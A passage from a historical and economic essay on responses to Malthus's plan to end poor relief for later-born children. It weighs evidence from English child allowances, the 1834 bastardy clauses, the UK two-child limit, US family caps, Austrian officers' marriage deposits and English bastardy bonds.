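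Arthur Young, a well-known writer on farming, called Malthus's plan "horrible" and said carrying it out would be a great injustice. He thought a labourer who saw his neighbours living comfortably on three or four acres was right to blame a society that denied him the same. In 1800 he had proposed giving every country labourer with three or more children half an acre for potatoes and enough grass for a cow or two. Malthus replied that this would encourage marriage far more than the poor laws did, because people feared workhouses and parish officers but would be tempted by land and cows. He also asked what would happen to a labourer's second and third sons once all the common land was gone.

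The dispute brought the two men somewhat closer. By 1806 Malthus was willing to see "some kind of compact with the poor", in which labourers might receive a little land if the legal duty to provide relief ended. He mentioned a trial at Long Newnton in Gloucestershire, where a Mr Estcourt reported striking success from letting land to labourers. But Malthus warned that no such experiment was complete until the next generation had grown up. A parish's poor rates might fall after it handed out plots, but the tenants' children might later need plots too.

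The essayist William Hazlitt attacked the plan as a danger to the poor. His *Reply to the Essay on Population* began as three letters in William Cobbett's newspaper, the *Political Register*, between March and May 1807. He published the book anonymously that year, and it is reprinted in *The collected works of William Hazlitt*. According to a catalogue note by the auction house Christie's, Hazlitt's circle had disliked the first edition of the *Essay* but could treat it as one speculation answering another. The second edition proposed an actual change in the law, and Hazlitt wrote against the use of Malthus's theories in legislation. He objected to lawmakers using population figures against people who could not defend themselves, so better figures would not have satisfied him.

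Cobbett gave Malthus the nickname "Parson", which stuck, although Bonar says Malthus never seems to have been more than a curate. In an open letter of 1819, Cobbett argued that the poor had a right to relief because the laws of property shut them out from the land. Before those laws, he argued, a hungry man could take what the earth produced. He gave up that freedom when he entered society, and society owed him protection from starvation in return. This directly answers the passage about nature's feast, in which Malthus treated the owners' possession of the table as a fact of nature. Cobbett saw their possession as an arrangement made by people, with obligations attached.

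William Godwin, the radical philosopher whose hopes for a society of equals had provoked the first *Essay*, returned to the subject in *Of Population* (1820) and tried to refute Malthus's theory. He describes a government that had worked for more than 250 years to increase the numbers of a native people. It had good laws and hospitals, and it made early marriage universal, yet he says the population had not grown at all. If so, early marriage alone does not make a population grow. But heavy mortality could explain the failure, and Malthus had always said that deaths could hold numbers down. The example therefore does little damage to Malthus's view of English relief, which did not expose labourers to the same dangers.

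The economist David Ricardo, and later the writer Harriet Martineau, supported Malthus in calling for the gradual abolition of the poor laws. HET Website lists the economists James Mill, J. R. McCulloch and Senior among those who wanted to keep the system but reform it. They could accept that relief on the existing terms encouraged poverty without agreeing that a whole generation should lose it.

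### What Parliament made of the plan

Samuel Whitbread, a Whig member of Parliament, brought Malthus's theory into the House of Commons in February 1807, when he introduced a bill to reform the poor laws. He praised Malthus and accepted much of his reasoning about population, but refused to abolish relief. Hazlitt's letters appeared while the bill was under discussion. Malthus replied to Whitbread in a published letter that he did not want Parliament to act on the plan until the upper and middle classes were convinced it was necessary and the poor understood the reasons for it.

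That condition supports the defence of Malthus in Turner's *The Educational Ideas and Influence of Thomas Robert Malthus* (1991), which argues that he did not intend to make the poor suffer more. In Turner's account, he wanted the state to provide schooling for everyone so that people would understand why they should delay marriage, and ending relief was part of this larger plan for improvement. But the plan in the *Essay* provides for one year's notice and a clergyman's address, and does not delay the law until the schools are in place. A labourer who had never learned to read would still have lost his claim if he married eighteen months after the law.

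Turner also credits Malthus with influencing members of Parliament, chiefly on public education, and says that parliamentary committees sought his opinion. In 1821 James Scarlett, a lawyer and member of Parliament, introduced the relief bill that came closest to Malthus's plan. It would have refused relief to able-bodied men who were single when it passed, and to any family they later had. It would also have capped the poor rate, a measure Malthus had thought unfair. Scarlett met strong opposition and withdrew the bill.

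In 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law, which Senior helped to write. It aimed to replace payments to people in their own homes with relief inside a workhouse, much in the spirit of the workhouses Malthus had suggested in 1798. The law tried to make relief unpleasant for everyone who asked, rather than ending a child's claim because of its parents' wedding date, as his 1803 plan would have done. The *Essay* helped to make relief harsher, but no English law ever adopted the two cut-off dates.

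### Mill's defence of marriage laws

John Stuart Mill agreed with Malthus that it was wrong to have children without the means to raise them, but he took the opposite view of laws restricting marriage. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that the continental laws forbidding marriage to couples who could not prove their means "do not exceed the legitimate powers of the State".

Mill's defence of individual freedom allowed the state to forbid marriage between people who could not show they had the means to support a family, because such a law restrained them from injuring others. His principle protected people only in conduct that concerned themselves, and having a child creates another person who has to live with the result. He thought it a crime against the child to bring it into the world without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life. In a country with too many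 people, he added, parents of large families also harmed other workers, because their children would compete for jobs and lower wages. He left open whether such a law was wise, which he said depended mainly on local conditions and feelings.

Malthus and Mill disagreed about who is harmed when a man marries without the means to support a family. Malthus allowed the marriage because the punishment fell on the man who had made the mistake. Yet when he answered the objection about innocent children, he said that by an invariable law they must suffer for their father's conduct. He can't easily hold both positions, because if the children suffer, the marriage is not mainly the father's own concern, and Malthus loses his reason for calling it unjust to prevent it. Mill's account of the harm is more consistent.

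Malthus could have objected that officials are bad at judging who will be able to support a family. He might also have said that a ban prevents couples who would have managed from marrying, whereas his own rule affects only those who later need help. Both are strong points about whether such a law would work well, but Mill had deliberately separated that question from whether the state had a right to pass one.

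Mill had already described the continental laws in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), using reports Senior had collected for an official inquiry into foreign poor relief. In Norway a man had to satisfy the clergyman that he was settled well enough to maintain a family. In Mecklenburg a couple needed a dwelling. Craftsmen in Dresden could not marry until they became masters, and a man in Lübeck had to prove that he had regular work and also pay for the uniform of the citizens' guard. In Württemberg, according to the reports, a couple needed to own together roughly 800 to 1,000 florins in large towns, 400 to 500 in smaller ones and 200 in villages.

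A florin was a gulden, so Wendelin Raidt, who had 195 gulden in land and cash in 1858, would have fallen five short of the village figure. The comparison is loose, because the reports were more than twenty years old and Württemberg had since tightened its law. Still, it shows how small a difference in wealth could decide whether Mill's principle allowed the state to stop a couple from marrying.

The survey also raises a difficulty for Malthus. He had travelled in Norway, found the poor there better housed and fed than in England, and attributed this almost entirely to the preventive check. But if Norwegian clergymen could refuse to marry a couple who had no secure living, some of the restraint he admired may have come from the kind of prohibition he opposed.

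Mill's evidence for the benefits of these laws is weak and came largely from diplomats and officials. The British minister in Munich, for example, credited Bavaria's strict marriage law with keeping down the number of poor people. But he did not compare Bavaria with a similar state that lacked such a law, and he left out Bavaria's many births outside marriage. Those births matter a great deal to Mill's argument because he wanted to prevent the birth of children with poor prospects, and the law directly prevented only marriages.

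Mill knew that a couple could marry without having many children. As a young man, HET Website reports, he had been arrested for handing out pamphlets on contraception in the London slums. Malthus rejected contraception as immoral and feared that people would work less hard if they could limit their families at will, so he assumed that a poor couple who married would have a large and hungry family. Mill did not have to assume this. If a couple could wait to have children until they had saved enough, his principle gave the state a reason to discourage the birth but little reason to forbid the marriage.

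Mill also wrote in the *Principles* that the state could guarantee work at good wages to everyone who was born, but would then have to ensure that nobody was born without its consent. Otherwise the number of people with a claim would grow until the guarantee failed. The Württemberg communes had accepted both the guarantee and the restriction, whereas Malthus wanted to remove the guarantee.

### The German case against the marriage laws

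Germans who lived under these laws objected to them on different grounds from Malthus. Karl Braun, who had mocked the communes' fear of overpopulation, called the marriage rule compulsory celibacy for people without means. Lipp quotes Braun's judgement from the later 1860s that the rule was as uneconomic as it was unjust and immoral, and his wish that Germany had never known it.

The word "celibacy" was polemical, because many of the couples were not celibate, but that fact helps Braun's case against Mill. A state may well have the right to stop people from having children they can't support. But if its law stops them from marrying and many have the same children anyway, those children often have a weaker claim on their father and a poorer start in life. On Mill's own terms, such a law could add to the wrong it was supposed to prevent. One point in the law's favour is that refused couples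 probably had fewer children than they would have had in marriage.

The workers' associations that petitioned the King of Württemberg in January 1865 appealed to a natural right to marry and to their equality as citizens. Mill would have rejected the first claim, at least for couples with no prospect of supporting a child. The second is harder for him to answer. A fair test of whether a couple could support a child would have had to count their wages, and the councils did not. Even if Mill's principle was sound, the law did not apply it accurately, so the petitioners could have accepted everything in *On Liberty* and still kept much of their complaint.

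Moritz Mohl, the deputy who had opposed the restrictions in 1853, wanted to deal with the poverty itself by lifting restrictions on the trades as well as on marriage. Lipp quotes him as arguing that where it was easier to earn a living, there would be few poor people and morals would improve of their own accord. The Inner Mission and the government, by contrast, thought that people had to become more disciplined before they could safely have more freedom.

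Mohl's proposal also differed from Malthus's. Both men wanted people to be free to marry, but Malthus thought larger families would soon use up any higher earnings unless the poor learned to delay marriage. Mohl thought people who could earn a decent living would behave well without a threat. Some officials came to hold a similar view. In January 1864 an opinion from the interior ministry of Württemberg, where the government had spent three decades restricting marriage, spoke of leading natural drives into "the healthy path of family life".

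Lipp writes that Mohl turned out to be right, because the good effects he had predicted from better wages and freer movement appeared after 1871, along with the fall in births outside marriage. The speed of that fall suggests that free marriage caused most of it at first, because couples could marry within weeks of the repeal while wages took years to rise. But free marriage might not have been enough without better opportunities to earn a living, since landless people in the Gurk valley gained the same freedom and did not marry in larger numbers.

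## Whether withholding support lowers births

Parliament never tried Malthus's plan, so nobody can measure how many births it would have prevented. But governments have often added or removed part of the support that poor families receive for a further child, and researchers have studied how births changed. The allowances that English parishes paid during Malthus's lifetime are the closest to his plan in time, while the United Kingdom's two-child limit, which had a fixed cut-off date, is the closest in form.

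### Child allowances under the old Poor Law

Before 1834 many English parishes paid child allowances, weekly sums for labourers with large families. *Malthus Was Right After All* (Boyer 1989) reports that about 75 per cent of rural parishes paid them in 1824 and 50 per cent in 1832. They were most common in the grain-growing south-east, where 80 per cent of parishes still paid them in 1832. Parishes usually paid a shilling and a half a week for each child beyond a certain number. A farm labourer earned about £28 a year, so each allowance added roughly 14 per cent to his income.

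Of the south-eastern parishes that paid child allowances in 1832, 36 per cent began with the third child, 43 per cent with the fourth and the rest with the fifth or later. If a couple had a child every two and a half years and the parish counted only children under ten, a third child brought in payments worth 63 per cent of a year's earnings where allowances began with the third child. Where they began with the fourth, the third child brought in nothing and the fourth brought in 34 per cent of a year's earnings. If Malthus was right, births should have been highest where allowances began with the third child.

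The historian James Huzel tested Malthus's claim in 1980 and concluded that it should "be turned on its head". He looked at 22 parishes before and after they abolished allowances, compared 11 Kent parishes that topped up wages and paid child allowances with 18 that did neither, and sorted 49 Kent parishes by their policy on child allowances. In each comparison, allowances either made no difference or were associated with relatively low birth and marriage rates and high infant mortality.

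Boyer objects that Huzel did not separate the effect of the allowances from that of other local conditions. A parish might have stopped paying because wages had risen or food had become cheaper, and labourers who were better off might then have married and had more children. In that case, births would have risen after abolition even if the allowances had encouraged births.

Boyer used a regression to estimate how births varied with allowances, holding constant labourers' income, population density, housing, infant deaths, cottage industry and plots of land for labourers. He measured births per 100 families between 1826 and 1830 in 214 parishes across twelve south-eastern counties. Birth rates were 25 per cent higher in parishes that began allowances at the third child than in parishes without allowances, and 17 per cent higher in those that began at the fourth.

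These figures depend on a correction for errors in the birth counts. A parish that missed some births would seem to have both a low birth rate and a high infant death rate, since Boyer measures infant deaths per 100 births. Without the correction, his estimates are 13 per cent and 11 per cent. The direction is the same, but the effect of starting at the third child is about half as large.

Birth rates were also 17 per cent higher in parishes that started allowances at the fifth child, which is odd because their allowances were worth much less and some families with five children would have received nothing. Boyer suggests that these parishes may have kept paying until the children were older, or that couples had children closer together to qualify, but he had no data to check either idea. Another possibility is that the parishes without allowances, a small minority in the south-east, had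 lower birth rates for some reason he did not measure.

Parishes might also have adopted allowances because they already had many large families. Boyer tested for this and found no sign of it, but the test is weak. It used the share of men in farming and the distance from London to predict which parishes paid allowances. Distance predicted little, and the share in farming could have affected births in ways other than through allowances.

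Boyer also found that a 10 per cent increase in the number of families per house went with a 2.8 per cent lower birth rate, which supports Malthus's view that a shortage of cottages held back early marriage. Plots of land made no difference to the birth rate, contrary to Malthus's warning to Arthur Young, but the plots were usually under a quarter of an acre, much less than Young had proposed.

In *Welfare reform, 1834*, Clark and Page later used the large local differences in relief before the new Poor Law to estimate the social costs of relief. They found no evidence of any of the costs that Malthus and other economists had alleged. If extra births count among these costs, as Malthus thought they did, this finding is hard to reconcile with Boyer's. Boyer's parish data make a modest effect on births in the south-east more likely than none, but they can't establish its size.

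Boyer's findings on child allowances also do not test a complete withdrawal of support, because a labourer in a parish without allowances could still apply for other relief if his family was destitute. Boyer could not tell whether allowances led couples to marry earlier or to have more children once married, which matters because Malthus's plan depended mainly on when people married.

### The bastardy clauses of 1834

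The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 made it much harder to get support for children born outside marriage. Under the old law, local magistrates could order a father to pay for his child's keep. According to *Bastardy Under the New Poor Law*, the act moved these cases to the county Quarter Sessions and allowed only the officials who ran poor relief to bring them. These officials also needed evidence to support the mother's account of who the father was, which was often impossible to find. In practice, the mother alone was responsible for the child until it was 16.

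As it stood in June 1834, the Poor Law bill would have ended a father's liability for an illegitimate child altogether. The reformers expected this to make women more cautious, but critics in the Commons thought it let men off. Hansard reports that a member named Miles complained that the bill in effect declared "that the woman was the seducer, and the man the seduced". The final act left only a difficult route to holding the father liable, through the Quarter Sessions.

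Miles's objection is also a reason to doubt that births would fall. The clauses raised the cost of an illegitimate child to the mother and lowered it for the father. A man who knew he would probably never have to pay had less reason to avoid a pregnancy, or to marry the woman afterwards. The effect on births therefore depended on whether the clauses changed women's behaviour more than men's.

By August 1844 one peer who had believed in the clauses admitted that he had been "deceived". According to Hansard, he told the Lords that illegitimacy had fallen in some parts of the country but had "on the whole increased". This is a politician's impression, but it carries weight because it contradicted his earlier opinion. England began civil registration of births only in 1837, so no reliable national count exists from before the act. If illegitimacy did rise, the wider European increase may have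 been the cause.

Parliament changed the clauses in 1844 to let a mother apply to local magistrates herself for an order against the father. Nutt (2010), in *Illegitimacy, paternal financial responsibility, and the 1834 Poor Law Commission Report*, attributes this partial reversal to the clauses' unpopularity. Some members doubted that fathers would pay. According to Hansard, a Mr Henley said in July 1844 that parishes had recovered less than five shillings of the money they spent under the old orders, citing evidence from the commissioners who had designed the new Poor Law.

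Nutt thinks the commissioners misrepresented how the old system worked. He uses parishes' answers to the commission's own questionnaires to show that parishes could make fathers pay. If he is right, the clauses took away money that some children would have received, with no clear evidence that they reduced the number of such children. But the clauses can't show how people would have responded to Malthus's plan, because under them a destitute mother and her child could still enter the workhouse.

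### The two-child limit

In July 2015 the British government announced that it would stop paying means-tested benefits for most third and later children. The rule applied to children born on or after 6 April 2017 and cost families about £2,845 a year for each excluded child. Families could still receive Child Benefit, a smaller payment that did not depend on a low income. The exceptions included adopted children, multiple births and children conceived without consent.

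Like Malthus's plan, the limit gave notice, in this case 21 months, and then excluded children based on a date. Malthus's date for legitimate children applied to the parents' wedding, but the limit's applied to the child's birth, so even a couple who had married long before 2015 lost support for a third child born after the cut-off.

Officials were inconsistent about whether they wanted fewer births. They wrote in their impact assessment that people might respond by having fewer children, but in 2019 the government told a parliamentary committee that the policy was not meant to limit family size.

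*Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?* (Reader, Portes and Patrick, 2022) estimates the effect of such a cut in England and Wales. It combines official birth records with a large household survey, and uses lower-paid occupations as a sign that a family was likely to receive benefits. The table shows the share of women in each group who had a child in an average year.

| Women aged 16 to 45 | 2015–16 | 2018–19 | Change in percentage points |
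|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more children, lower-paid occupations | 7.54% | 6.45% | −1.09 |
| Two or more children, higher-paid occupations | 3.68% | 2.87% | −0.81 |
| No child or one, lower-paid occupations | 8.23% | 8.25% | +0.02 |
| No child or one, higher-paid occupations | 6.45% | 6.39% | −0.06 |

The birth rate among women with two or more children fell in both occupational groups, so most of the fall in the lower-paid group can't be due to the limit. The fall was 0.28 percentage points larger in the lower-paid group. Among women with no children or one, whom the limit did not affect, the lower-paid group's birth rate rose by 0.08 points relative to the other group's. Without the limit, a similar relative rise would have been expected among women with two or more children, so the estimated effect is the sum of the two figures, a reduction of 0.36 points. That is 4.8 per cent of the earlier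 birth rate, or about 5,600 births a year.

Even this small effect is uncertain. When Reader and colleagues identified poor families by whether they received benefits, the same calculation gave an increase of 0.32 points, which they sensibly treated as no effect. When they counted 2017 as a year after the change, the estimate in the table fell to 0.19 points. They also found that the trend in the proportion of births that were third or later children changed around 2017, but mainly among families in higher-paid occupations, whom the limit should hardly have affected.

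In the journal version, Reader, Portes and Patrick (2025) added a regression discontinuity, which compares births close to either side of the cut-off. They reported "little to no decline" among low-income families. This conclusion is more cautious than the 2022 version's and fits the mixed results better.

Earlier research had suggested a much larger effect. Reader and colleagues put the loss at about 14 per cent of income for a family on £20,000 a year, so each 1 per cent of lost income went with a fall in births of about 0.34 per cent. British benefits had become more generous in 1999, and the corresponding figure from a study of that change was about 1.5 per cent. (They describe 0.34 as an upper limit because most affected families probably had higher incomes. But the loss would then be a smaller share of income, and the response to each 1 per cent would be larger.)

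The contrast with the parishes Boyer studied is even greater. A child allowance there was also worth about 14 per cent of a labourer's income, yet he estimated that birth rates were up to 25 per cent higher where parishes paid one. This may be partly because villagers knew what their parish paid, whereas about half of the affected families interviewed about the modern limit said they had not known about it when they conceived. The true share is probably lower, because the interviews left out women whom the limit had persuaded not to have another child. Under Malthus's plan, fewer parents would have been unaware of the rule, because the clergyman would have explained it whenever he read the banns.

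*Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035*, a review of policies in several countries, reports that a Spanish payment of €2,500 for each birth raised fertility by 4.7 per cent and that its cancellation lowered fertility by 5.7 per cent. Spain is thus a counterexample to the idea that people respond more to a new payment than to a cut, though that may be true elsewhere. Parents could hardly overlook a single large payment at birth, so the Spanish case supports the idea that awareness matters.

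The *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act 2026* abolished the British limit nine years after it began. The act became law on 18 March 2026 and applies to benefit periods that start on or after 6 April 2026. Children the limit excluded now count towards their family's payments, but the act does not repay what the families lost.

The limit lasted only nine years, so it provides little evidence of how people would respond to a rule they expect to be permanent. It also affected only families who already had two children, so it provides no evidence on whether couples would delay marriage or a first child if they expected no help at all.

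### Family caps in the United States

In the 1990s many American states introduced family caps, which denied a mother on welfare the usual increase in cash assistance if she had another child. The family kept its existing grant and could still receive food stamps and public health insurance for the new baby. A family cap applied only if the mother was already on welfare when she became pregnant, whereas a British family could lose support even if it was not claiming benefits at that point.

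New Jersey was the first state to adopt a cap. Researchers at Rutgers University evaluated it for the state by randomly assigning some welfare recipients to the new rules, and reported fewer births and more abortions among women under the cap. But many women in the comparison group wrongly believed the cap applied to them too, which undermined the experiment. According to Reader and colleagues' summary, later studies of New Jersey and other states mostly found no effect on births.

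Kearney (2004), in *Is There an Effect of Incremental Welfare Benefits on Fertility Behavior?*, compared states that introduced caps at different times, much as Knodel had compared German states. She examined births to women aged 15 to 34 between 1989 and 1998 and found no reduction. Her data were precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 1 per cent.

Most women in that age range were not on welfare, so births among recipients could have fallen by more than the 1 per cent limit for the whole group. If a tenth of the births were to women on welfare, for example, their births could have fallen by 10 per cent without the overall fall exceeding 1 per cent. Kearney therefore also looked at groups with high rates of welfare use, and her data ruled out large falls in their second and later births. In the working-paper version, she even found increases among unmarried women who had dropped out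 of high school, about a year after a cap began. A cap is unlikely to have encouraged these births, which suggests that other changes were affecting them at the same time.

The wider American welfare reform of the 1990s, which also introduced work requirements and time limits on aid, may have had a larger effect. In a working paper, Fung finds that the reform reduced births, mostly between 1993 and 1997, but that the states' early experiments with welfare rules did not drive the decline. The whole reform threatened a mother's income more than a family cap did, so her result leaves open the possibility that withdrawing support more completely would deter more births.

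Nearly half of all states adopted caps, but several later dropped them. *The Fertility Response to Cutting Child-Related Welfare Benefits* reports that 17 states still had one in 2018. California repealed its cap in 2016 and New Jersey did so in 2020.

### Births avoided and children with less support

Even if the two-child limit prevented 5,600 births a year, many more children were born under it. In 2018 and 2019, women on benefits in England and Wales who already had two or more children had about 59,000 births a year, judging by the survey figures that Reader and colleagues used. Some of these children were exempt, but the limit still excluded roughly ten children from support for every birth it prevented. Malthus's argument for accepting the hardship of innocent children depends on a much larger deterrent effect.

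Brothers and sisters born before the cut-off lost out too, because a family shares its income. In 2022 the limit affected 450,000 households with 1.4 million children, according to a Cato Institute research brief by Reader, Portes and Patrick. They conclude that the limit mainly increased the extent and severity of child poverty. It clearly made affected families poorer, but poverty among larger families had been rising since 2013–14, before the limit began, so the limit can't explain the whole rise.

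Estimates of what abolishing the two-child limit will achieve give a better idea of the scale. The government expects abolition to lift 450,000 children out of poverty (*Two child limit scrapped*, 2026). The trade union Usdaw (2026) cites an estimate by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that studies poverty, of about 400,000 fewer poor children in April 2026 than a year earlier. Both are forecasts based on incomes, and neither counts children who fall below the poverty line for other reasons or families who gain money but remain poor.

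A rule that withdrew all support might deter more births because parents would have more to lose, but each child born anyway would lose more too. The cuts in English relief after 1834 suggest how serious that loss could be. *The new poor law and the health of the population* (2026) estimates that they raised mortality among rural children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent, a pattern that fits the reformers' policy of reducing allowances for larger families.

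Boyer estimated that child allowances made the English birth rate in 1832 8.7 per cent higher than it would have been without them. Suppose that ending them cut births in one district from 1,087 to 1,000, and that 100 of those 1,000 children would normally have died between their first and fifth birthdays. If mortality at those ages rose by 8 to 10 per cent, the district would have 87 fewer births and 8 to 10 more deaths. The comparison is rough because the mortality estimate covers cuts in all kinds of relief. If Clark and Page are right that generous relief had none of the social costs its critics alleged, the extra deaths might have come with no reduction in births.

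## Deposits and bonds that set money aside for the family

Under Malthus's plan and the later benefit limits, a child's support depended on what its parents had. The Austrian army, by contrast, required an officer to lodge a marriage deposit (*Heiratskaution*) before he could marry. The income from this capital would help support the couple and, after his death, his widow. In England, the father of an illegitimate child often signed a bastardy bond, in which he promised to cover what the child cost the parish. The deposit is closer to an endowment because the officer had to provide the money before the wedding, whereas the father only promised to pay.

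### What an Austrian officer had to lodge

Most of the Austrian rules in Wienbibliothek's *Von den Heirathen* ("On Marriages"), a chapter of a collection of military regulations, date from 10 June 1812. An officer needed his superiors' permission to marry, and normally no more than a sixth of a regiment's officers could have wives. The bride needed a good reputation and a suitable family background. The couple also had to prove a secure yearly income on top of the officer's pay.

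Before 1812, the army set the deposit by the face value of the capital. From 1812, it set the deposit by the income the capital produced, and the income required depended on rank. The last column of the table shows the capital needed to produce this income at 5 per cent.

| Rank at marriage | Yearly income required | Capital at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Major to colonel | 600 gulden | 12,000 gulden |
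| Ensign to captain | 400 gulden | 8,000 gulden |
| Regimental doctors, head bakers and others ranking just below officers | 200 gulden | 4,000 gulden |

These were paper gulden, whose value in silver fluctuated. Serving generals needed no deposit. An ensign had to deposit as much as a captain, so the rule was hardest on the youngest officers. A married officer did not have to add to his deposit when he was promoted.

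A captain's bride would need government bonds with a face value of 8,000 gulden to receive 400 gulden a year if they paid 5 per cent, or 10,000 gulden if they paid 4 per cent. She could also secure the 8,000 gulden on property. The army allowed debts of up to two thirds of the value of farmland or half the value of a house, so she would need land worth at least 12,000 gulden or a house worth at least 16,000, free of other debts.

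The Court War Council, the army's central authority in Vienna, checked and kept the papers, and the couple could not marry until it had confirmed the deposit. The couple then collected the 400 gulden themselves every year. If the captain died, his widow went on collecting it.

The rules protected this income from most of the couple's debts. Creditors could take at most a quarter of it if it was 400 gulden or less, and at most a third if it was higher. The captain's household would therefore keep at least 300 gulden a year. A creditor could register a claim on the capital but could not be paid until the army released the money.

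The army released the deposit when the wife died. During her lifetime, it released the money only in certain cases, such as when her husband left the service completely, or when she was a widow and either qualified for a military pension or married a civilian. Divorce was not one of these cases, so on a strict reading the capital stayed on deposit if the couple separated. That does not establish which of them would have received the income.

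The deposit protected a wife much better than it protected her children. The sum was the same whether a couple had no children or eight. If the wife died first, the army released the capital even if she left small children. The children might inherit it if it had belonged to their parents, but not if an uncle had lodged it and wanted it back.

### Borrowed deposits and lost capital

A couple without 8,000 gulden might try to borrow it. A friend could lodge his own bonds in their name and secretly keep collecting the interest. The couple could then marry but would have none of the income the deposit was supposed to provide.

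The rules made it difficult to use a borrowed deposit. A couple who lodged the deposit themselves had to prove that they owned it and would receive the income. If someone else provided it, he had to sign the income over to them from the day he lodged it until the bride's death. A friend might therefore go without his interest for forty years, which few people would do as a favour.

The husband could still defeat the rule by privately promising to repay the friend out of his salary. The army examined documents, so it probably would not have noticed such a promise. Its precautions suggest that it expected some couples to cheat, but don't show how many did.

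Honest deposits could also fail. According to Wienbibliothek's text, capital secured on property in Hungary and Transylvania was often lost, even though counties and towns had registered the claims. The army responded by refusing such deposits unless the local authority accepted liability for the money whenever the property changed hands. It also made the military offices that approved a deposit liable for any mistakes in it. In principle, a widow therefore had someone to pursue if the paperwork proved worthless.

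### Who could afford to marry

Low pay made the deposit a serious obstacle. From 1851 the lowest-paid lieutenants earned 400 gulden a year and the highest generals 8,000, according to Vienna's Museum of Military History. Junior officers often went into debt to live as the army expected. Few could have saved a deposit from their pay, so most needed a rich family or a rich bride.

Dangl's study of officers' families in Hungary, *Dôstojník, manželstvo a rodina v Uhorsku (1850 — 1914)* (2011), describes middle-class parents' efforts to marry a daughter to an officer and the drawbacks of such a match. It opens with a story by the Hungarian writer Zoltán Thury in which a retired officer on his deathbed advises his son never to marry, or to do so only if he gets a million, because nothing is more terrible than a poor military family.

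By the eve of the First World War, about 70 per cent of junior officers in the Austro-Hungarian army were single. *The First World War*, a history of the monarchy's last years, attributes this to deposits that they could not afford. The deposits probably explain much of it, but many of these men were young and would have been single in any profession. The rules of 1812 also normally allowed only one sixth of a regiment's officers to be married, or ten out of 60, which would have kept most officers single even if all of them had been rich. The Court War Council could allow more if a match offered the officer "very special advantages", which presumably meant money, so a wealthy bride could help a couple get past both the deposit and the limit.

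The rule protected only families formed with permission. An officer who married without permission lost his post and his marriage was void, so his wife and children had neither a deposit nor his pay.

The army could have avoided paying widows' pensions without requiring a deposit, by letting brides give up their claims, but it explicitly refused to let officers marry on those terms. In its rules, the army gave the standing of the officer corps as a main reason for the deposit. An officer's destitute widow would have embarrassed the corps even if the treasury owed her nothing.

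Ordinary soldiers did not have to pay a deposit. Eight in every hundred infantrymen and four in every hundred cavalrymen could marry with full benefits, including free lodging for their wives. A soldier on leave could marry outside this quota if his wife proved that she could support herself and her children. She then had no claim to army housing, hospital care or a payment on his death. Like Malthus's plan, this rule withheld support, but it did so on a small scale and also required proof of means.

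Prussia also required deposits from its officers. In Bavaria, the Bayerisches Hauptstaatsarchiv's *Hauptmann Gassner, 4. Jäger Bataillon*, a War Ministry file of 1827, concerns a captain's deposit. Lodging a deposit also incurred stamp duties and fees, which the same archive's *Stempelgebühren und Taxen bei Errichtung einer Heiratskaution*, a police corps file, covers. The Bavarian deposit may have done more for children than the Austrian one, since the archive's *Göschel'sche Feldwebelswaisen*, a file of 1872, links a marriage deposit to a sergeant's orphans. That file also suggests that the requirement extended below the rank of officer.

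### How an English bastardy bond worked

An unmarried pregnant woman who was likely to need relief had to name the father before a magistrate. The father could then sign a bond, usually agreeing to pay a weekly sum for the child. If he broke the bond, he owed the parish a much larger penalty.

In London the penalty was often £60 to £80, according to London Lives' *Bastardy Bonds*, an introduction to surviving bonds from one city parish. Few fathers had that much, so friends or relatives usually signed as sureties, which made them liable too. In April 1775, Thomas Kidder and William Tasker bound themselves for £80 over the pregnancy of Elizabeth Burr, whose child was Kidder's. They did not have to hand over the £80 when they signed, but the risk of owing it gave Kidder a reason to keep paying and Tasker a reason to make sure he did.

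A father could instead pay one agreed sum to cover everything, including the child's later apprenticeship. The University of Cambridge's alumni magazine reports that parishes took a lump sum from poor men and from those they thought might run away, while other men paid weekly. A lump sum is closer to an endowment because the father can't stop paying partway, but he paid it to the parish, and it might be too small. *Bastardy or Illegitimacy in England*, a genealogy firm's guide, quotes a rule of 1800 from Stockton in Shropshire that set the minimum at £18 18s (378 shillings). At 2 shillings a week, that would have lasted 189 weeks, or a little over three and a half years.

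The parish had to pay the rest if the child lived longer, and saved money if the child died sooner. This was an unfortunate incentive, since illegitimate children were about twice as likely to die as those of married parents.

Weekly payments were hard to enforce when a father fell behind. In 1752 Peter Adams, a married man with nine children, had a daughter with Ann Cain in the Sussex village of East Hoathly and signed a bond to pay 18 pence a week. According to *Accounting for illegitimacy*, his payments became irregular four years later. Thomas Turner, who managed the parish's poor relief, learned that he could enforce the bond only by suing, and spent two years coaxing Adams to pay. In July 1758 Adams paid £8 15s 6d, equal to 117 weeks at the agreed rate, to settle his arrears and cover the child's keep up to the age of seven. Until then the parish had borne the cost.

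### Whether the money reached the child

The parish normally passed the weekly sum on to the mother. In a chapter reprinted in Econlib's *Bastardy*, the Poor Law commissioners of 1834 wrote that parishes almost always paid her the amount the magistrates had ordered, even if the father paid nothing. In Totnes in Devon, the parish still gave one mother the full 2s 6d a week, although the father had left years earlier without paying. The parish's duty of relief was therefore the child's main protection, and the bond served to protect the ratepayers.

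The commissioners wanted to end this system and chose evidence that supported their case. They complained that a widow in Totnes received no more than 1s 6d for a legitimate child, less than many unmarried mothers received. A witness in Sunderland claimed that mothers spent the money on themselves and let their children "run wild". Paying the mother could not guarantee that the child would benefit, but his remark is weak evidence that children usually didn't.

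The historian Samantha Williams found that only about 20 per cent of fathers paid in London, compared with around 80 per cent in the West Riding of Yorkshire, according to the University of Cambridge's *Supporting London's bastard children*. The commissioners reported that the parish of Croydon, near London, recovered about a fifth of its costs. The Yorkshire figure supports Nutt's argument that parishes could make fathers pay, so the commissioners were wrong if they took places like Croydon as typical. *The maintenance of bastard children in London, 1790–1834* (Williams, 2016) reports that even in London some fathers paid for a surprisingly long time.

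The money could be a noticeable part of a parish's income. According to accounts in a history in the Wellcome Library, one Westminster parish received between £112 and £135 a year "For Bastard Children" from 1685 to 1687, equal to 12 to 15 per cent of what it raised in rates. The accounts list this money as general income, beside the rates and church collections.

Bonds were much harder on poor men than on rich ones, though they did not reserve marriage for the wealthy. A man who could not find sureties might go to jail before anyone had tested the accusation against him. The commissioners cite an apprentice under eighteen in Exeter who faced five or six months' confinement because he had no security to offer, although he denied having sex with the woman. The threat of jail also pushed some poor couples to marry, as Malthus complained, whereas the officers' deposit prevented poor couples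 from marrying.

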